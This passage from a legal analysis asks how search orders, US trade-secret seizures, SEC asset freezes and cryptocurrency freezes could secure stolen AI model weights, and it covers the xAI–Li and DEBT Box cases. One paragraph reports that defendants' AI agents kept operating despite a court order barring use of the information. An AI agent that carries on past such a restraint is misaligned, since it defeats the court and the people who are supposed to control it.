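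Lord Justice Arnold, writing for the Court of Appeal, held that TBD had committed "significant and very serious" breaches of the order. He upheld the requirement that TBD pay for a fresh review of the documents, although the court let one of the defendants' law firms do the work. He reasoned that a search order is meant to preserve evidence, not to give the claimant an early look at it. Someone has to read paper documents to know which ones to keep, but an image of a device preserves everything without being read, so the claimant has no need to look before the defendant can be heard.

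Arnold therefore told judges to consider imaging first and, if they order it, to presume that a traditional search is unnecessary. Except in unusual cases, the expert should keep the images unopened until the return date. The defendant should then normally review them and disclose the relevant documents, as in any other lawsuit. If the judge lets the claimant search the images instead, the parties must agree on the method or the judge must approve it. Fennell (2024), in *Digital Evidence and Imaging Orders*, adds that imaging is often much cheaper than a traditional search.

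The 2025 model order requires an independent IT expert to make two copies of each device and account, and it bars the claimant from inspecting either copy without the court's permission.

### Searching a developer's servers

Several of these reforms would suit a search for stolen weights. An independent supervisor would be useful but would need technical help, because a solicitor could not tell whether an engineer was shutting down a server or starting a transfer. The restriction on commercial rivals would matter even more than it did in *Lock*, since the claimant would probably be another AI developer and the servers might hold the defendant's own research. The ban on reading the images before a hearing would also protect that research.

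Other safeguards suit model weights less well. A two-hour delay for legal advice is reasonable when the evidence is in a filing cabinet, but in that time a 10-gigabit connection could move nine copies of the trillion-weight model. The model order forbids the defendant from using the devices during the delay and lets the IT expert enter early to watch. But an employee working from home could still log in to the servers, and someone waiting in the lobby would not see it.

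The order deals with this partly by covering online accounts. A developer that rents its servers must give the expert its passwords, wherever the servers are. Jennings, de Jongh and Oakley note in *Search and imaging orders* that the expert's colleagues can copy the accounts remotely. They also warn that it can be hard to tell which devices and accounts the defendant controls, for example when employees use their own laptops for work. Mary Young, a solicitor writing in the New Law Journal in 2025, thought the model order still left gaps over cloud data and enforcement.

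Imaging would also disrupt an AI company's business. Jennings and her colleagues, who supervise these searches, say that copying usually takes at least a few hours and sometimes several days. The defendant can't use the devices until the expert has finished. A developer whose servers answer customers' questions would in effect have to shut down temporarily. The judge could return each machine to use once the expert had finished with it, or exclude the machines that serve customers, but the machines that serve customers also hold the weights.

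The larger difficulty is that imaging, like other ways of preserving data, creates more copies, and the expert might have weaker security than the developer. The model order forbids the defendant from destroying the listed items, removing them from the premises or parting with them, but it does not expressly forbid copying. Once the imaging is finished, the defendant can use the devices in the ordinary course of business. A claimant worried about weights would need to ask for an express ban on copying or transferring the files, using the space the model order leaves for further prohibitions.

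Even then, the search would depend on the defendant's cooperation, as it did in 1975. Someone prepared to risk prison can keep the door shut and copy the files while the supervising solicitor reports back to the judge. Section 7 did not change this, because it allows the court to order someone to permit entry but does not allow the claimant to force it. A regulator that expected resistance would need the power to send in officials who can enter without permission.

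## Seizure without notice under the US trade-secret statute

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which President Obama signed in May 2016, lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when someone steals it. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can also ask the judge to send officers to seize property before the accused person has heard about the case. Congress wrote this power for secrets that someone is about to copy or carry abroad, so it is the closest existing American model for an emergency seizure of weights.

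According to Westlaw Journal Intellectual Property (2020), some critics thought the seizure power unnecessary because judges could already grant restraining orders, and others thought it impracticable or even unconstitutional. *Ex Parte Seizures and the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a critique written while Congress was considering the bill, called it odd to protect an intangible secret by taking physical objects and warned that companies could use seizures against competitors. It also argued that trade-secret cases are especially unsuited to one-sided hearings because they depend on disputed facts.

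### What the judge must find

Congress responded to critics by imposing many conditions, listed in *Civil proceedings*, section 1836 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. A judge may order a seizure only in "extraordinary circumstances", and only of property that officers must take to stop the secret from spreading. The owner must file a sworn statement, and the judge must make eight findings, each clearly supported by specific facts.

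Several of these findings resemble the ordinary test for a restraining order. The court must find that the owner is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the person facing seizure took it by improper means, or conspired to. It must also find that the owner would suffer immediate and irreparable injury without the seizure. Finally, refusing the order must harm the owner more than granting it would harm the accused person's legitimate interests, and substantially more than granting it would harm anyone else. The harm to others would matter a great deal if the stolen files were on a server that other customers also used.

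The owner must describe with reasonable particularity what the officers should take and, as far as is reasonable, say where it is. The accused person must actually possess both the secret and the property to be seized. The owner must not have publicised the request.

The remaining two findings are about how the accused person would behave. The judge must find that, given notice, this person or an associate would destroy, move or hide the material, and that a temporary restraining order or similar order would fail because the person would evade or disobey it. The findings are separate because someone might delete files on hearing a rumour of a lawsuit but still obey a judge's direct order to hand over a laptop. According to IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2021), the hardest point for owners to prove is that an ordinary order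 would be inadequate.

### What the officers may do

Federal law enforcement officers serve the order and carry out the seizure. The judge sets the hours and decides whether the officers can use force to enter locked areas. Unlike an English search order, the seizure therefore does not depend on consent. The trade secret's owner and the owner's agents can't take part. If the officers want technical help, the judge can let them bring an expert who has no connection with the owner and has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

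The seizure must be no broader than necessary and, as far as possible, must leave the accused person's legitimate business running. The court then takes custody of the material. Neither side can access or copy any of it before the hearing unless the judge allows access. No one can connect a seized drive to a network without both sides' consent, and either side can ask the judge to have the contents encrypted. The court can also appoint a special master, an independent person who separates the stolen information from everything else and helps return the rest.

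The judge must hold a hearing within seven days, unless the accused person and anyone else harmed by the order agree to another date. The owner must prove its case again at the hearing, and if it fails, the judge must end or change the order. The owner must also provide security in advance. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the owner for damages on the terms provided by trademark law, which has its own procedure for seizing counterfeit goods without notice in the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief*.

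The ban on copying is probably the most useful of these rules for model weights. An English imaging order creates more copies of the model, whereas American officers could put the existing drive in a court's safe, disconnected from the internet. The rules work best if an engineer has taken the only stolen copy on a portable drive and the employer knows where the engineer lives.

### How often judges grant it

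No complete count of seizures exists, partly because courts seal many of the rulings. An early review, *The DTSA's Ex Parte Seizure Order*, found two grants and five refusals among all the cases known at the time. Managing IP's *The grey areas of trade secrets cases under the DTSA* also counted two grants, when owners had filed more than 300 lawsuits under the Act. Judges have granted others since. *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings* (Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder, May 2026) looked back over ten years and described the remedy as "sparingly sought and rarely granted". Seizures are rare even though trade-secret lawsuits are common, with a record 1,552 new federal cases in 2025 according to the economic consultancy CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026).

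*Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016) was one of the first cases in which a court granted a seizure under the statute. Mission Capital, a New York real-estate finance firm, accused a former employee, Christopher Romaka, of downloading its contact lists to his own computer. The judge first tried a less drastic measure, ordering Romaka to appear in court. When he failed to appear, the judge sent the US Marshals to copy the lists for the court and delete them from his computer. According to Mondaq, the judge refused to authorise the seizure of other material because Mission Capital had described it too vaguely.

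Romaka had already ignored one court order, so the judge had evidence that he would disobey another. Waiting for a holder to disobey one order before issuing a stronger one is a sensible way to protect people from unnecessary raids, but it would protect model weights poorly because the holder may already have sent the files elsewhere.

In *OOO Brunswick Rail Management v. Sultanov* (2017), the judge refused to order a seizure. Brunswick, a Russian railcar-leasing company, said that a former executive had emailed its confidential documents out of the company and kept his work devices. The judge instead ordered him to deliver the devices to the court without opening or altering them. According to Orrick's *Courts Still Heavily Favor Rule 65 TROs Over DTSA Ex Parte Seizures* (2017), the court also ordered Google and Rackspace, a hosting company, to preserve data. If the executive obeyed, these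 orders gave Brunswick much of what a seizure would have achieved. The order to Google and Rackspace may have been more reliable, because neither company had any reason to help him.

Other judges have reasoned similarly. In *Magnesita Refractories v. Mishra* (2017), a judge used the ordinary rule on restraining orders to have a laptop seized, then held that the new statute did not apply because the ordinary rule "did the trick", as Holland & Knight (2018) reported. Attempts to delete evidence have not always led to a seizure under the statute either. Fish & Richardson, a law firm, describes a case in which a judge ordered a seizure after defendants had tried to delete computer files and had given false information. It contrasts this with *Henry Schein v. Cook*, in which a former employee had tried to erase emails and the judge only ordered her to preserve data.

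The critics' fear of widespread abuse has therefore not come true so far, although the few cases are little guide to how the power would work if judges used it often. The power may still be useful even though judges rarely grant seizures. Five Minute Law's *Did the federal trade secret statute's new ex parte seizure remedy live up to the hype?* attributes the low number of grants mainly to how much a judge can already do with an ordinary restraining order. But it also points out that a defendant who receives such an order can delete or transmit the files before complying. Damages would not make up for the release of a dangerous model on the internet, though they might for a leaked customer list.

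### xAI and its former engineer

The best-documented AI case so far is xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had worked on its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files that he had renamed and compressed from his work laptop to a personal storage system, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

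xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs, and emailed Li that day to demand the files back. On the same day, xAI alleges, he changed the password to the account that held them. Li and his lawyers met xAI twice that week, and according to xAI he admitted in writing that he had taken the files. On 18 August he signed an agreement to let its experts search his devices and accounts. xAI put off going to court because he seemed to be cooperating. It then found that he had left out the new password, which he said he could not remember, and had not disclosed several other accounts.

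xAI sued on 28 August and asked for a temporary restraining order rather than a seizure. Judge Rita Lin held a hearing on 2 September with Li's lawyer present and granted the order that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, supply the passwords and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. It immediately barred him from using, copying, transferring or deleting the files. He also could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with its staff, until xAI confirmed that it had deleted everything.

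The court moved quickly, issuing an order that covered cloud accounts as well as laptops in five days, including a holiday weekend. By then, 39 days had passed since the alleged copying and 22 since xAI had discovered it. A faster ruling would not have shortened the 17 days xAI took to discover the alleged copying, or the 17 it then spent negotiating and preparing to sue. The demand letter also gave Li the warning that a seizure without notice is meant to avoid.

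Li's right not to incriminate himself was another obstacle. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order, but worried about its effect on a possible criminal case. Lin let Li identify any terms he refused to obey on this ground and asked both sides for written arguments by 8 September. Li could object to the demands for devices, passwords and testimony, through which xAI would learn where the copies were, but Lin saw no such problem with the bans on copying and disclosure.

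xAI might have had a fair argument for a seizure by the end of August. A changed password and undisclosed accounts are good evidence that someone will evade an order. But the important files were in an online account, and officers who took his laptop would still have needed the password to get at them.

The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but it describes what Li allegedly stole only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" and does not say that he took weights. Bloomberg Law described the accusation as theft of the company's "entire code base". Unlike weights, training code would help a competitor only if it also had the data, chips and months needed to build a model. No American judge appears to have ordered a seizure of model weights under the Act, though a sealed order would not be public.

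### Later AI cases

xAI also sued OpenAI, and that case shows how difficult it can be to reach a company that hires the people accused of taking files. In February 2026, Lin dismissed the claim because xAI had described eight employees who left for OpenAI but no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Some of them had allegedly downloaded source code before leaving. xAI tried again, and by the end its case rested on the allegation that Li had disclosed methods for training Grok, as Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas of AI Distillation* explains. Lin dismissed the claim for good in June. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code,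 Ex-Staff* (2026) reported the ruling). A company that was running stolen weights on its own servers would have more trouble explaining itself, but the owner would need evidence of this before a judge could order a seizure.

Smaller AI companies have also used restraining orders. In November 2025, Juries.AI sued its former co-founder Vincent Sheu and applied the same day, without notice, for a restraining order. A federal judge in San Jose granted it in the district court's *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025).

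In *Capconvert v. Brown* (2026), a judge barred a former employee and his new company from using his old employer's information, or AI tools built with it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, kept running anyway. The former employee argued that the agents' activity was distinct from his own conduct, but the magistrate judge disagreed and found that the defendants had violated the order. Backup software that copies files to another site every night would raise the same problem under an order freezing weights. The holder would have to find and stop every such program, and the order should state that requirement.

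### Stolen weights, and weights that nobody stole

The Act gives the secret's owner the right to request a seizure. An intelligence agency that learned of the theft of a developer's weights could warn the developer but could not apply in its place. The US Attorney General can sue for an injunction against violations of the wider trade-secret chapter, which also covers economic espionage, but the seizure provision is for private lawsuits.

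The seizure power is also hard to apply to stolen weights on a rented server. The cloud company possesses the disks but has not stolen anything, so a judge could not make the required finding of wrongdoing against it. The thief may not "actually possess" a disk in someone else's data centre. A judge could still order the cloud company to preserve the data, as in *Brunswick*, or order the thief to hand over the passwords, as in Li's case. For weights in the cloud, an ordinary restraining order may therefore be more useful than a seizure order.

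The Act can still apply if the server is abroad. It covers conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the offence. Copying files from an office in California to a server in Singapore would count. But US Marshals have no authority to enter the data centre there. The judge can order a thief who is still in the United States to delete the files or surrender the account. If the thief has also left the country, the owner needs help from a foreign court or the hosting company.

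The Act provides no remedy against a developer that moves its own weights. As xAI states in its complaint, misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using the trade secret "of another". A developer that sends its model to a foreign subsidiary, sells it to a buyer the government distrusts or publishes it has not misappropriated anything, however dangerous the model is. Publication also ends the secrecy the Act requires, so even the developer could not then use the Act to get the weights back.

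## Asset freezes by securities regulators and the DEBT Box case

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, can ask a federal judge to freeze a company's property on behalf of investors, who may not yet know that anything is wrong. Unlike a private owner seeking a trade-secret seizure, the SEC does not need to have lost anything itself. A regulator trying to freeze model weights would be in a similar position, so the SEC's experience is a useful guide to how such a regulator might use the power.

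The SEC typically files a complaint under seal, which keeps it off the public record, and at the same time applies for a temporary restraining order (TRO) and an asset freeze without telling the defendants. It often also asks the judge to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company. The SEC's lawyer must certify in writing what the agency has done to notify the defendants and why notice should not be required.

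### What a freeze order contains

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. PreIPO Corp*, Judge Donald Middlebrooks of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida granted an order against PreIPO and two individuals on 15 August 2023, the day after the SEC applied for it. The order forbade them to break the securities laws, which they already had to obey, so a breach would now also be contempt of court.

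The freeze stopped the defendants from moving, selling, pledging or withdrawing their assets, including cryptocurrency. It also covered Boss Global Advisory Group, a "relief defendant", meaning a party that the SEC does not accuse of wrongdoing but believes holds the proceeds. Any bank, broker or other person holding the assets had to keep them in place once notified of the order. The defendants had to give a sworn statement of everything they owned, where it was and what it was worth. They also had to list every account they controlled, even through a relative or friend, and could not destroy or alter records.

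Middlebrooks found good cause to believe that the defendants would otherwise keep hiding or moving assets. The order states this finding in one sentence, without the evidence, so the defendants had to look for the evidence in the SEC's papers. The agency had six days to serve those papers. The hearing was set for 7 September, but the order would expire on 29 August unless the judge extended it.

There seems to be no national count of these freezes or total for the money they have recovered. One of the few figures comes from the SEC's Salt Lake City office, which told a judge in 2023 that it had obtained emergency relief from Utah's federal court at least seven times in ten years. That count excludes any failed applications.

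### The SEC's lower burden

A private litigant seeking a TRO must normally show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of harms favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. In many federal courts, the SEC has to show only that it is likely to win and that the defendant is reasonably likely to repeat the violation.

The leading case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Unifund Sal*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 1990. In January of that year, trading in the American drug company Rorer surged just before the company announced merger talks. Two days after the announcement, the SEC sued several foreign buyers for insider trading. They included Unifund, a Lebanese investment company that made about $1.5 million on the trades, and Tamanaco, a Panamanian company. A judge froze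 their accounts and barred them from trading in those accounts without the SEC's approval.

The appeal court held that the SEC did not have to show a risk of irreparable injury. The statute directs judges to grant the SEC a restraining order or injunction "upon a proper showing" and "without bond". Judge Jon Newman also relied on decisions from the 1930s and on the Supreme Court's 1944 view that the public interest, rather than the rules of private litigation, should govern injunctions that enforce a statute. *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (Masella and Gershel, 2024) traces the principle to a 1975 decision that described the SEC as a "statutory guardian" of the public interest rather than an ordinary litigant.

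Newman recognised that a person whom a court wrongly restrains at a government agency's request may have no way to recover the loss, because agencies post no security and have sovereign immunity, which protects the state from being sued without its consent. He suggested that this might be why courts deny the government an alternative test open to private litigants, under which a weaker case is enough if the applicant faces irreparable harm and has much more to lose than the other side. He also held that the SEC must make a stronger case for a more burdensome order, because judges have discretion over injunctions and some injunctions have very serious consequences.

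He called the SEC's case against the two companies "thin", because the agency had not identified who leaked the news. He struck out a ban on future insider trading, which would have put the companies at risk of contempt whenever they traded. He kept the freeze but let the companies trade freely as long as they kept three times their Rorer profits in the accounts, enough to cover the maximum civil penalty. For Unifund, that was about $4.6 million. The freeze would end after 30 days unless the SEC was ready for trial.

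Courts disagree on whether to use the lower test. Masella and Gershel report that the federal appeals court covering Florida uses it and that a federal judge in California adopted it in 2023. The federal appeals court covering Utah doesn't let judges relax any part of the ordinary test.

### The DEBT Box application

DEBT Box was a cryptocurrency business that sold what it called node licences, mainly through a marketing company, iX Global. On 26 July 2023, the SEC filed a sealed complaint against 18 defendants, alleging a fraud that had raised at least $49 million, and applied for a TRO, an asset freeze and a receiver. Chief Judge Robert Shelby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah detailed the events that followed in an 80-page opinion, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (2024).

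The SEC told Shelby that the defendants were moving investors' money abroad. Its main example was iX Global, which it said had closed its Bank of America accounts in June and withdrawn more than $720,000. It also quoted a YouTube video in which Jacob Anderson, one of DEBT Box's principals, said the company had moved its operations to Abu Dhabi and would be under Abu Dhabi's control, "not the SEC".

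Shelby heard the SEC alone on 28 July, the day after he received the case. The agency had argued only for the lower test, and he told its lawyer, Michael Welsh, that he could not apply it. He accepted that the SEC was likely to win but was prepared to refuse the order because it had not argued irreparable harm. Welsh offered to argue it at the hearing, and Shelby took a break to consider. When the hearing resumed, Welsh said that the defendants had closed about 33 bank accounts in the previous 48 hours. Shelby granted the TRO and the freeze and put a receiver in charge of DEBT Box.

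In fact, no one had closed any of the defendants' accounts in those 48 hours, or at any time that July. Staff had been phoning banks to check balances and had heard about some closures, without realising that the SEC already knew of them. Laurie Abbott, an investigative lawyer, said she told Welsh during the break that staff had learned in the past two days of closures, but Welsh told the judge that the closures had happened in the past two days. Abbott noticed the error immediately but said nothing. She had little experience of court and worried about interrupting, according to the SEC, and afterwards she did not think the statement mattered. The SEC eventually counted 24 accounts closed over several years, at least half of them by the banks.

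The $720,000 had also stayed in the United States. Bank of America had closed iX Global's accounts, and iX Global had moved the money to a credit union in Sandy, Utah. The SEC's own application included records of the deposit as exhibits.

Some evidence pointed to a move to the Emirates. The defendants had sent about $1.35 million of investors' money there, but the last transfer the SEC knew of was in December 2022, seven months before it applied for the freeze. A DEBT Box payment of $35,000 in June 2023 carried the note "Set up office in UAE", but it went to one of the defendants, and nothing showed that he had sent it abroad. In the video, Anderson was answering a viewer's question about the SEC's pressure on cryptocurrency companies and explaining that Abu Dhabi had clearer rules. He spoke of moving operations, which the SEC presented as moving money.

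### How the order came apart

The first TRO lasted ten days. Shelby said he would renew it unless someone objected, and nobody did, so he renewed it on 7, 17 and 29 August. On 12 September, more than six weeks after the hearing, the DEBT Box defendants asked him to dissolve it. The iX Global defendants did the same two days later. They produced letters from the banks and pointed to the analysis by the SEC's accountant.

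Welsh checked with his colleagues and learned that his statement about the 48 hours was false, but the SEC did not correct it. Its written reply called the defendants' accusations "outlandish and explosive". It now claimed that staff had learned shortly before the hearing that two accounts had lost much of their money, which it called "consistent with" what Welsh had told the judge. Shelby considered this perhaps the starkest sign of bad faith, because the SEC knew about the error by then and had changed the wording to cover it.

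The judge dissolved the temporary restraining order on 6 October, ten weeks after granting it, and began to wind up the receivership. On 30 November he issued an order to show cause, which required the SEC to explain why he should not punish it. In December the SEC admitted that its lawyers had presented inferences as facts, but denied bad faith. Fortune (2023) reported that the SEC's enforcement chief, Gurbir Grewal, apologised. The agency also assigned new lawyers and promised mandatory training. In January it asked to drop the case while keeping the right to sue again.

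On 18 March 2024, Shelby found that the SEC had committed "a gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress" and ordered it to pay the legal costs of the temporary restraining order and the receivership. To impose this sanction, he needed clear evidence that the SEC's claims had no factual basis and that it had made them for an improper purpose; negligence would not have been enough. He rejected the SEC's claim of sovereign immunity because a federal statute makes the government liable for lawyers' fees on the same terms as other litigants. He took no view on whether DEBT Box was a fraud.

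On 28 May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah awarded $1,821,824 in fees and costs in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing Inc*, of which $746,942 went to the receiver. The iX Global defendants had also asked for their business losses, but the award did not cover them. James Franklin, who represented himself, asked for at least $29,788 and received nothing, partly because his invoices did not show which work concerned the temporary restraining order.

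Shelby dismissed the case without prejudice the same day, which left the SEC free to refile, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After ‘gross misuse of power,’ prosecutors must pay $1.8M* (2024). The SEC does not appear to have done so. Welsh and another SEC lawyer, Joseph Watkins, had resigned in April, according to CoinDesk's *SEC to Shutter Office Behind Failed DEBT Box Crypto Lawsuit* (2024). In June the SEC announced that it would close its Salt Lake City office, citing "significant attrition" (Fortune, 2024).

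The legal test did not change elsewhere. In October 2023, the month Shelby dissolved the TRO, a New York judge used the lower test to freeze the assets of Mykalai Kontilai, whom the SEC had accused of fraud. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the order.

### The harm and the safeguards

Shelby described the harm in general terms: "companies were seized, assets were frozen, and lives were upended." Masella and Gershel report that DEBT Box's token lost more than 56 per cent of its price within days, or over $340 million in market value, and that some defendants could not pay for basic living expenses. The fall in market value probably overstates the freeze's effect, because holders could not all have sold at the old price and a public accusation of fraud would have hurt the token even without a freeze. But the defendants did lose control of their money and businesses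 for ten weeks.

The defendants' motion exposed the error. The ten-day limit should have forced an earlier check, but the judge renewed the order whenever no one objected. People who have just lost access to their bank accounts may need several weeks to find a lawyer and answer a complicated case. A limit would protect them better if the SEC had to prove its case again at each renewal, even if no one objected.

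Because Shelby required a showing of irreparable harm, the SEC had to make claims about bank accounts and transfers that the defendants could disprove. Under the lower test, the SEC might have obtained the same freeze without mentioning the accounts, since Shelby already thought the agency was likely to win. The defendants would then have had to attack the fraud allegations themselves, which would have taken much longer.

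An SEC lawyer at the hearing knew that the judge had heard something false but did not correct it, despite the duty of candour. The sanctions, which came almost eight months after the first order, may make the SEC more careful next time, but they could not undo the ten-week freeze.

### Who pays when the regulator is wrong

In *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013), the UK Supreme Court decided that a regulator enforcing the law does not normally have to give the undertaking in damages expected of a private claimant.

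The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, accused Sinaloa Gold of promoting its shares without authorisation or an approved prospectus. In December 2010 the FSA obtained a freezing injunction without notice. One clause of the order stated that the FSA gave no undertaking in damages, but another, taken from the standard form, committed it to compensating third parties for losses. The FSA asked the court to remove that commitment, and Barclays, where Sinaloa had six accounts, objected on principle.

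Lord Mance sided with the FSA, and the other four judges agreed with him. A private claimant chooses to sue for its own benefit and can fairly risk its own money. A regulator acts for the public, often because it has a duty to, and its budget is limited. It might hesitate to act if it had to accept open-ended liability. English law also gives no general right to compensation for loss that a public body causes while carrying out its functions, unless the body acts maliciously or breaches human rights. Mance added that a judge might discharge an injunction even though the regulator had done nothing wrong in asking for it.

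The FSA did agree to cover third parties' reasonable costs, such as a bank's expense in searching for the defendant's accounts. Mance thought it sensible to treat costs differently from losses, because such costs are limited and losses might not be. A judge can still require an undertaking to cover losses in a particular case, and anyone who fears a loss can ask the court for one. But Mance applied the same starting point to the hearing without notice, when the people who might lose money are not there to ask.

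The objection is that innocent people then pay for the regulator's mistakes. Mance accepted that they might suffer losses that no one would make good, and told judges to bear this in mind. Adrian Zuckerman, a law professor, had argued in 1994 that an undertaking encourages the authorities to take more care before they interfere with someone's liberty. DEBT Box partly supports him, since an agency that expected to pay for the defendants' losses might have checked who had closed the accounts. But Mance's worry about hesitation is also reasonable, and it would be stronger with a large AI developer, whose lost revenue could exceed a regulator's whole budget. A regulator that risked owing that much might wait for certainty while the developer copied its weights.

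### What a weights regulator could borrow

A statute like the SEC's would fill a gap in the law of freezing injunctions by giving the agency its own right to go to court, even if it was not owed money. Orders under the statute could also bind intermediaries, as the PreIPO order did. A cloud company with notice of such an order would have to stop transfers, as a bank would.

If a cloud company ended its contract with a developer and the developer moved its weights to another American data centre, the server logs might look like those of a developer emptying its storage before leaving the country. The agency would need to find out who ended the contract and where the files went. The SEC failed to answer the equivalent questions about the $720,000. An agency lawyer should also have to tell the judge which claims are inferences.

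*Unifund* offers a way to act on weak evidence without doing too much damage. A judge could forbid transfers outside the developer's existing data centres for a few days, while letting it serve customers and restart its machines. The agency would have to prove more to shut the model down or put a receiver in charge. The loosened freeze in *Unifund* left some risk that the companies would lose money by trading. A judge could not accept the equivalent risk with weights, since a single copy outside the permitted data centres might defeat the order.

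British financial law had an even faster tool, which Mance described in *Sinaloa*. The FSA could freeze the assets of a firm it had authorised, without going to court, by imposing a requirement on the firm's permission to do business. If it notified the firm's bank, the bank could refuse the firm's instructions without breaching its contract. A bank that paid the money out anyway owed the FSA the same amount. A licensing system for AI developers could give a regulator similar control over cloud companies, but the penalty would have to work as a deterrent, because a cloud company cannot undo the release of a copy the way a bank can replace money.

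## Court freezes of cryptocurrency and how they differ from freezing a file

Cryptocurrency is more like model weights than any other asset that courts regularly freeze. It exists only as data, and whoever controls it can send it across the world in minutes. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is a set of entries in a shared ledger called the blockchain. Thousands of computers store this ledger, and anyone can read it. Each coin is recorded at an address, which has a long secret number called a private key. Whoever knows the key can transfer the coin to another address. The ledger shows every transfer but not who controls the addresses.

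Before judges could freeze cryptocurrency, they had to decide whether it could be owned and how to issue orders against unidentified thieves.

### A ransom in bitcoin

In October 2019, hackers encrypted a company's computers and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The company's insurer paid 109.25 bitcoins, worth $950,000, and traced 96 of them to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. An exchange lets customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency, so Bitfinex probably knew who controlled the address, but the insurer did not.

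In December the insurer applied to Mr Justice Bryan without notice. According to the official case summary of the High Court's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), he heard the application in private because publicity could prompt the hackers to move the coins or attack again. He granted a proprietary injunction, which protects specific property that the claimant says it owns. This is easier to get than a freezing injunction because the claimant does not have to prove separately that the defendant might dispose of the assets.

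The insurer could claim the coins only if they were property. Lawyers had long relied on an 1885 judgment that recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can possess, such as a bag of gold, and rights a person can enforce by suing, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, but Bryan decided that the 1885 judges had not meant to exclude everything else, and noted that courts had already treated milk quotas and carbon allowances as property. He then found that bitcoin met a 1965 test, under which a thing must be definable, third parties must be able to identify it and take it over, and it must have some permanence.

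The order also required Bitfinex's operators to identify the person who controlled the 96 bitcoins, and required that person to identify the hackers. Bryan postponed the insurer's requests for a freezing injunction and for separate disclosure orders. He noted that judges had disagreed about whether an English court could order a foreign institution to hand over information.

In its 2024 consultation *Digital assets as personal property*, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, counted at least 23 first-instance decisions that treated cryptocurrency as property. Most concerned temporary orders, where judges hear limited argument and the other side may not dispute that cryptocurrency is property.

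### Defendants without names

English courts made orders against unknown people before they used such orders to freeze money. In 2003, the publisher Bloomsbury did not know who had taken copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel. A judge ordered the takers to return the copies and not to reveal the contents. He held that an order could describe people instead of naming them if the description made clear who was covered and who was not. In 2017, another English judge extended the idea to a freezing injunction against hackers who had stolen £6.3 million through a company's email.

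Lee (2022), in *CLM v CLN and others*, relied on both decisions when he introduced these orders in Singapore. The claimant, an American entrepreneur, was on holiday with acquaintances at his apartment in Mexico in January 2021. One night he read the combination of his safe, which held recovery codes for his digital wallets, over the phone to one of them, possibly within earshot of the others. The next evening, someone emptied the wallets in three minutes, taking 109.83 bitcoins and 1,497.54 ether, another cryptocurrency. Because the claimant still had his phone, he believed the thieves had found the codes and used them on another device.

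By late April, he had traced 15.3 of the bitcoins, about 14 per cent, to accounts at two exchanges with operations in Singapore. In June, five months after the theft, Lee granted a proprietary injunction over the stolen coins and a worldwide freezing injunction for about $7.1 million. The orders applied to anyone who carried out or assisted in the theft, but not to companies that had merely hosted or traded cryptocurrency. The exchanges had to disclose the account holders' details, balances and transactions.

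The disclosure helped the claimant identify two suspects, who had hidden their locations and did not answer the emails serving them with the orders. In November, Lee allowed him to add both as defendants. But between late June and mid-October, after the injunction, about 0.7 stolen bitcoin had moved to wallets at other companies or at one of the original exchanges. The amount was small, but the transfers show that an order against an unknown thief does not disable the thief's private key.

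### Who can actually stop a coin

A freeze therefore usually depends on an intermediary. Investigators follow transfers on the ledger from the address that received the stolen coins until they reach an address belonging to an exchange. Many exchanges hold their customers' private keys, so customers cannot move coins without the exchange, and a court can freeze the coins by ordering it to block the account. Thieves can avoid exchanges for a while, but most eventually need one to turn coins into ordinary money.

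The investigator has to act quickly, because an exchange may sweep a customer's coins into a pooled "hot wallet" and credit the customer's account, as a bank does with a deposit. In a 2023 English case, hundreds of transactions an hour passed through the pools that had received the claimant's coins. The judge considered it close to impossible to trace the coins there nine months later.

Stablecoins have a second point of control, the company that issues them. They are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can block an address so that the stablecoins in it cannot move, even if the thief holds the private key and never uses an exchange. Tether can also destroy the blocked coins and issue new ones to the victim. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can block or replace stolen bitcoin in this way.

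Even with these tools, thieves often move large sums before anyone can freeze them. Hackers took about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4 per cent had been frozen. Investigators could still trace more than two-thirds but had lost track of over a quarter.

### D'Aloia and the coins that moved first

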